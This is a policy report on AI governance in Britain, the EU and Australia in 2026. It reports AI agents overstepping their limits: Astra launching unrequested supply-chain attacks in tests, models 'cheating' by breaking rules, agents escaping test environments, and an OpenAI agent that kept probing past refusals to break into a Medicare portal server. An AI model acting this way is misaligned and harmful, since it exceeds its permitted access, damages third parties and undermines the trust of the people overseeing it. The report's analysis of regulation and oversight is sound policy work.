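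In a May 13 update, the institute reported that a later version of Mythos had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions gives this figure in *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* but did not check it against the institute's own text. The article adds that Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It did so in about 3 of 10 attempts.

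Ten attempts each are too few for a close comparison. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time. The results therefore do not prove that the later version was better, although it may well have been. Both versions could sometimes complete the whole attack, but their performance against a real company is less certain, because real networks differ and their defenders may notice an intruder and respond.

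The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, when a model goes beyond the task it was given or breaks rules it has been told about. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the institute's findings suggest more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. Cheating can also make test results misleading, because a model may get a high score by breaking the rules.

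In September the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra that covered both hacking ability and respect for limits. The testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. In a simulated environment, they checked whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* indicates that the targets included the maintainers of open-source software. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because an attacker who compromises such software can reach everyone who installs it.

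The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack without being asked to in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model might try the same attack and fail. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public version of Astra has.

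Socket describes another simulation in which Astra did better than Sol. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra's behavior raised 34 flags at the third level of severity or higher, and Sol's raised 73. The two results are compatible, because a model can misbehave less often in ordinary work and still be more dangerous in an unusual situation. A government that relied on either test alone would be misled. The institute published its findings on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun to release Astra, and no British official could have used them to delay the release.

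### Parliament's inquiries

The House of Commons science committee began its inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. In an interim report of August 2023, it warned that Britain could fall behind the European Union and others writing AI laws, and pressed the government to say whether and when it would legislate. Ministers and senior officials replied that no AI-specific law was necessary. They preferred to let existing regulators, such as those for finance or health, apply their own rules to AI.

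In its final report, in May 2024, the committee largely accepted this approach but called on the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if the regulators' powers proved too weak. It also wanted ministers to say what would trigger a law, such as a certain level of computing power or performance, and to report to Parliament every quarter. The Conservatives lost the July election before they had replied, which left the decision to Labour.

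In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee thought the government was too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety. It mainly recommended doing more for British developers and competition while dealing with immediate dangers such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. It considered warnings of human extinction exaggerated but could not rule out a catastrophe, and it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

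The government came closest to accepting that last point in the same month, when it said it would consider binding requirements for companies building the most powerful systems. It conceded that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities, but it did not propose a bill.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, was mainly concerned with harm that AI already does. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on September 14, 2026, deals with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of obtaining redress. Its examples include the profiling of prisoners, face recognition in public places and sexualized deepfakes. The committee's main recommendation was an AI bill providing for a single independent regulator that could impose sanctions. It also wanted Parliament to give the AI Security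 Institute a basis in law.

The government replied on November 20, six days after its two-month deadline. It stressed the role of existing regulators. It did not commit to a bill, a new oversight body or a statutory institute, and said only that it would keep the current framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

In November the Commons business committee, which Byrne chairs, went further on frontier models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards, including no legal right of access to models and no duty to report incidents or near misses. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its models meet it.

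The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wanted a new regulator with the power to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. The bill's rules would also apply during development, so they could cover an unreleased model like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

### The delayed bill

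Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government first planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit large language models to the institute for evaluation. It then delayed that bill, partly to align with the Trump administration, and planned a broader one on subjects including safety and copyright. Tech Monitor reported that the broader bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's program for the coming session. The speech, given on May 13, 2026, contained no separate AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted.

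Ministers who defend the voluntary system can point to the access it has secured. In ITPro's *Reports*, an August article on possible regulation, Narayan calls Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. The institute obtained Mythos Preview and Astra without a law requiring access, and its expertise gives developers a reason to cooperate. A legal duty might make them more cautious about disclosing weaknesses, especially if the tester could also punish them. Narayan does not reject compulsory testing, but says public safety matters more than the mechanism.

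Critics reply that developers' goodwill is least reliable when it matters most, because a developer that is behind schedule or expects a bad result has the strongest reason to skip a test. Some critics want to make the institute the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for this and for a ban on the pursuit of superintelligence. The business committee would have the institute supply evidence and a separate regulator enforce the rules. That arrangement is more likely to preserve the trust on which much of the institute's work depends.

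The events of September 2026 only partly support the critics. They showed how easily the institute can lose access, but if Politico's account is right, some of the pressure came from the White House, and a British law could not make an American company defy its own government. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would work best for products with many British customers. That condition would have had much less force with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners. A law would be more useful for requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers, since neither depends on early access.

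In September the committee chair Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Such bills seldom pass without government support. The government instead relied on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. That bill strengthens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centers and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

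These duties would fall mainly on an attack's victims and their suppliers. A hospital would have to report an intrusion by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent would not have to report it merely for being the developer. In October ministers said they would explore how the bill and the wider rules could deal with near misses and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

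Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, set out his position on November 30 before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He read from a letter by the institute's experts, which the government published at his request. The experts said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. They also wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes the passages.

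Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four aims are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good purposes. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

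Burnham said that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He acknowledged that the cyber bill does not deal with all the problems AI raises, and that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the November 2027 G20 summit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that there was still no timetable for an AI bill.

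One argument for waiting is that common rules would be easier for companies to follow and harder to escape by moving. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The business committee had warned against letting the search for an agreement delay safeguards at home. Two of the measures it recommended, reporting duties and whistleblower protection, would not need any other government's consent.

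## The European Union

The European Union already has many of the powers that the House of Commons business committee wants for Britain. Under the AI Act, a law that applies directly in all 27 member states, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models, order it to reduce a risk and fine it. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest, requesting information.

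### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would have faced strict rules, while most chatbots would have faced few. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, exposed a weakness in this design, which was that a single model could serve thousands of uses while its developer might have no duties.

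In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models as well. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as the French company Mistral. The negotiators compromised in December on basic duties for every general-purpose AI model and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU.

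All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from attack and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of such risks includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it covers much more than the hacking tests in President Trump's June order. Developers of models with systemic risk must meet these extra duties even if they release the models under an open license, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

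### The four bodies

The AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. It has about 125 staff, according to an AFP report, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission, which must keep it informed about enforcement against model developers. The board cannot fine companies.

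The advisory forum has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles in the forum, as do standards bodies (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

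The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, for renewable terms of two years. They advise on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, no country may have more than three members, and at least 80 percent must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair. The members include Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio.

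Members of the expert panel may not work for or have a contract with a model developer during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The rule sensibly allows past employment, since few people outside the companies have built or tested such models. The panel's membership resembles that of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but the EU panel also has a formal role in enforcing a law.

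### The qualified alert

The panel's most distinctive power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The process has four steps.

1. The panel identifies a ground for an alert. Article 90 of the Act gives two: reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The panel does not need proof, and it does not have to wait for an accident.
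2. The members vote. An alert needs a simple majority of the whole panel, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members that means 31 votes, even if many are absent.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. It must give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify the developer's point of contact.
4. The AI Office informs the AI Board, and the Commission decides whether to act. The Act says that it "may" use its powers, so it can also decline.

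The Commission can begin by requesting documents and other information under Article 91, and can then evaluate the model under Article 92. Before an evaluation, it normally needs to show that the information it received was insufficient, but the Act lets it investigate a systemic risk without doing so, particularly after an alert. An alert can therefore lead to an earlier evaluation.

The detailed rules for evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses outside experts and how a company can defend itself before being fined. The law firm CMS noted in its analysis of the draft that the Commission could require access to source code, model weights and the systems the model runs on.

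If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. It also gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 of the AI Act applies the 3 percent ceiling to ignored information requests too.

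### The 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations uses five times the European threshold, so it must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties unless it obtains an exception. The same model is at half the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, so the company would not have had to report it to the US government on the basis of its training compute. Running at full speed, a cluster just large enough to require reporting under Biden's order would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours and finish training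 this model in just under six days.

The lower threshold also covers much cheaper projects. At the chip price and speed used in the estimate for the AI Kill Switch Act, 10^25 operations cost about $17 million. The model in the example would cost about $87 million, too little to come under that bill.

The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. Better methods can produce a capable model with less training, and the count of training operations excludes the computing power the model later uses to work through problems. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. An alert from the panel can prompt such a designation. The Commission can also adjust the threshold.

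### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to show developers how to meet them. The EU published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show in another way that it complies.

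Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Decoder reported in *No grace period, no pause* (2025) that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had both called the code unworkable while it was being prepared.

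The legal duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, a company may have to meet the duties for its newer models but not yet for its older ones.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright. TVN24's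 *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

The safety questions covered protection against theft and attack, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published summaries of their training material.

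Despite the Act's powers, it is not entirely clear that the requests were binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". A legal analysis in Mondaq says that a company may decline a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, but that requests to the developers of the underlying models are legally binding. Article 101 supports this reading, because it allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

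The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in October about the summer's break-ins, including the breach of Hugging Face. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026). The scientific panel discussed loss of control with Virkkunen on October 9 and then added its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the panel's main questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

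The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced a qualified alert, a formal evaluation under Article 92 or a fine. The panel had influenced its first major case through ordinary advice rather than a qualified alert.

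### Accidents during testing

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents broke out during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

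The Commission's position has some basis in the Act. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU than about OpenAI's unreleased model, because the Act's introductory text excludes purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights.

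Timing is another difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could challenge a penalty for it. The question of what the companies have changed since then may be more useful to the Commission, because it concerns conduct after August 2.

### Burden, delay and staffing

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year postponement of the Act. They considered the rules unclear and thought the unfinished code went further than the law. "There is no pause," Regnier answered. The Commission did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, but it later proposed delaying those for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, because the technical standards were late. It acknowledged in a document published by the Council of the EU that such delays could raise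 companies' costs. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 or, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

The complaint that the AI Act is burdensome is strongest for ordinary businesses, which cannot easily follow rules whose standards do not exist. It is weaker for frontier developers, most of which signed the code of practice. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The AI Act places the same duties on American, French and Chinese developers, although most of the companies with the largest models are American.

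Other critics think the EU has moved too slowly. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face breach with "silence". Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The requests were a reasonably quick start by that measure, but the Commission has until early February to show that it will go further.

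The criticism that the AI Office has too few staff is harder to answer. Britain's institute can concentrate on testing and research, whereas the AI Office must also deal with copyright, transparency and legal cases. Benifei says its staffing comes nowhere near matching the risks. In July the Commission announced 38 additional staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself. These steps help, but most panel members have other jobs and cannot replace full-time engineers.

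More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would let officials compare companies without prescribing one method. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

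The Commission also depends on the US government for access to some models. After US export-control orders, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. When the US restricts access in this way, the threat of exclusion from the European market has as little force as a British testing law would.

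## Australia

Between 2024 and 2026 Australia had an expert group on AI safeguards, two parliamentary committees on AI, an AI Safety Institute and an AI Review Committee. The expert group helped to draft policy, the institute studies what models can do, and the Review Committee advises government departments on their own use of AI. When an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, none of these bodies had authority over OpenAI's test systems or could require the company to report the break-in.

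### The guardrails the government dropped

In early 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed a temporary AI expert group. It first met on February 2 and was to last until June 30, according to FST Media. Its job was to advise the industry department on "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, according to the terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). In September the department opened a four-week consultation on a set of options. It also issued a voluntary safety standard that businesses could follow in the meantime.

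By then the Senate had set up its own Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party, to examine the opportunities and impacts of AI for Australia as a whole. The first recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) call for a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, with general-purpose models explicitly listed as high-risk. Most of the other recommendations concern workers, copyright holders and Australia's own AI industry.

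The senators' reasons for treating general-purpose models as high-risk included the developers' secrecy, market power and use of copyrighted and personal material. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* also quotes a complaint about the companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions". Loss of control was not prominent among the reasons, but the proposed law would have placed testing and transparency duties on the developers. Australia still had no such duties on developers two years later. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, two senators from the conservative Coalition, agreed that AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges but did not want the rules to limit its benefits.

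The government did not table its response until April 1, 2026. It had already abandoned mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied on existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that experts disagreed about this choice. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan's approach of looking for gaps in the law before adding to it. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as produce text.

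The plan, like the US House task force's industry-by-industry approach, left no regulator responsible for a general-purpose model that a foreign company is still testing. The campaign group Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) had drawn attention to this problem ten months before the breach. Of the 64 experts in its study, 80 percent considered government measures inadequate against unauthorized actions by AI agents. A campaign group's panel is not a neutral sample, but this one had identified the right danger.

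### An institute without powers

The plan gave A$30 million to an AI Safety Institute, which began work in the industry department in early 2026. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, said the institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action against risks. A memorandum with the British government links it to the AI Security Institute in London.

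The institute was advisory and had no statutory powers. In May 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be in "every single part of our economy", and that the institute would help identify risks (MLex, *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says*, 2026). Six months later the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator.

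### The AI Review Committee

On June 22, 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on its own technology, announced the AI Review Committee. Its name could easily suggest a body that examines advanced models before their release, but its remit covers only the public service. It advises agencies on three kinds of matter:

- new uses of AI that an agency still rates as high-risk after applying safeguards, before the agency puts them into operation;
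- new uses that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel, also before they go into operation;
- serious AI incidents, once the agency has finished its own response.

If a welfare agency wanted to use a commercial model to sort benefit claims, the committee could ask how staff would check the model's decisions and whether claimants could challenge them. It would have no power to inspect the developer's laboratory or delay the model's release. The agency could reject the committee's advice, which is not binding. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* says that agencies remain responsible for identifying, assessing, managing and monitoring the risks.

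All six members come from within the federal government:

- Chris Fechner, the chief executive of the Digital Transformation Agency, who chairs the committee;
- Kate Conroy, the general manager of the AI Safety Institute;
- Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner;
- Michelle McGuinness, the national cyber security coordinator;
- Jo Talbot of the Australian Public Service Commission;
- Andrew Watson, the chief data officer of the Australian Taxation Office.

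These officials know how agencies work, but most of them review the plans of fellow public servants. The state of New South Wales has a body with the same name that also includes independent experts. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* says that state agencies must refer any system rated high or critical risk, which makes it harder for an agency to avoid review, although the state committee's advice is not binding either.

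### The Medicare portal breach

Three days before the federal committee's announcement, an OpenAI agent had broken into a website belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and nobody in the government knew. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in California).

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where researchers look up aggregate figures.

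The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, or had kept access to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

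The breach did little direct damage, but the government did not learn of it for 83 days. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12. OpenAI reported the incident on September 10 by emailing a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws.

Services Australia was also slow to respond. Its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. They took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it only on September 19, after an adviser to the minister for government services asked whether the agency had contacted the institute. Conroy and McGuinness, who both sit on the AI Review Committee, also found out that day.

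The documents also show that the agency's information security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to finish the investigation, but the agreement would have given the government, as well as the company, a say in when the public found out. Albanese announced the breach in late September, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and set up a task force to review it.

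### The hearing of October 6

Parliament had created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence before it knew about the breach. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the committee could examine any matter related to AI. Its main subjects were jobs, productivity, obstacles to adoption and Australia's own AI capability. It was also asked to review whether existing laws were adequate. Its 12 members came from both houses and included Labor, Liberal and independent members.

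At a public hearing in Sydney on October 6, the members asked OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, why the company had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon replied that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, looked for technical contacts and wanted to establish more facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he apologized and called the company's response "not good enough". He promised that in future OpenAI would notify an affected organization even before fully understanding what had happened.

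Kwon also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that the agents' use of three other government sites appeared normal and involved only public information. The government still relied largely on OpenAI's own review to find out how far the problem extended.

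OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, which involved searching about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. Kwon said this had allowed the company to report a newer incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The long delay over Medicare therefore seems to have been avoidable, but the newer incident also shows that agents were still getting into systems they should not have entered.

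Anthropic told the committee that it had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote afterward that the committee should have put harder questions to Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on October 21, the deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied such questions, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026).

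### Was it a crime?

Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and in September Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The federal police never opened a criminal investigation. They said in early November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they saw no need for further action. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC that OpenAI had probably not committed an offense under current law.

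Intent would probably be hard to prove, because OpenAI had asked its agent for health statistics, whereas a person who hacks a server usually means to do so. A review by federal agencies therefore proposed that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply if a model did something harmful and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions but would not have to prove that anyone ordered the attack.

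### The planned regulator

On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that developers would have to report incidents quickly, maintain security controls and let the AI Safety Institute assess their models. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to comply. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that open models would also have to be evaluated.

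Accepting the recommendations did not change the law, and several only ask the government to "consider" a measure. David Shoebridge of the Greens called the package a surrender to the technology industry because it left the toughest steps under consideration. Walsh doubted that fines would deter such rich companies and wanted their executives to face criminal liability. The Coalition supported the announcement. The government withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

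The joint committee published its own final report, with 46 recommendations, in late November. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) says the report calls for clear reporting deadlines, independent audits, more money for the AI Safety Institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". Regulators could not use certain compulsory incident reports to impose a penalty, but they could still investigate independently. This protection would make companies less afraid to report incidents early, although a regulator would need enough staff to build a case without using an incident report.

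Parliament passed one relevant law that month, the Digital Duty of Care Act of November 25. It requires online services, including AI chatbots, to protect Australians from serious harm, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* reports. The law deals with services that people use, so it would probably not cover an agent that escapes from a company's internal test.

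In early December companies could still choose whether to disclose such a breach. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. A reporting duty would have helped with only part of the 83-day delay over Medicare, because 54 days had passed by the time OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident. To shorten that first period, developers need to monitor their agents during tests, which the planned rules on security controls could require.

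Enforcing those rules abroad will be harder. The joint committee suggested that laboratories training models overseas could meet the requirements through other countries' AI safety institutes. Australia would then not have to pay to place its own evaluators in California, but the foreign institutes would need the necessary access and permission to share their findings. Australian security agencies want OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia, which they believe would give the government more access and influence. The companies say this would require changes to copyright law, which Australian artists and publishers oppose.

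## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Australia hopes to rely on foreign testing institutes, which would require governments to cooperate on AI safety. The first large attempt to organize such cooperation was a series of four summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. Governments signed a joint text at each summit, and companies also made promises in Seoul. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the results of the first three summits as voluntary, and the New Delhi declaration is voluntary too. That declaration had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Park text and left out its warnings of severe harm.

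### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the meeting to find the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. His predecessor Liz Truss publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister of science and technology.

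On November 1 the 28 countries present and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, published in full as the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misused a model or because a model unintentionally failed to follow human intent. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

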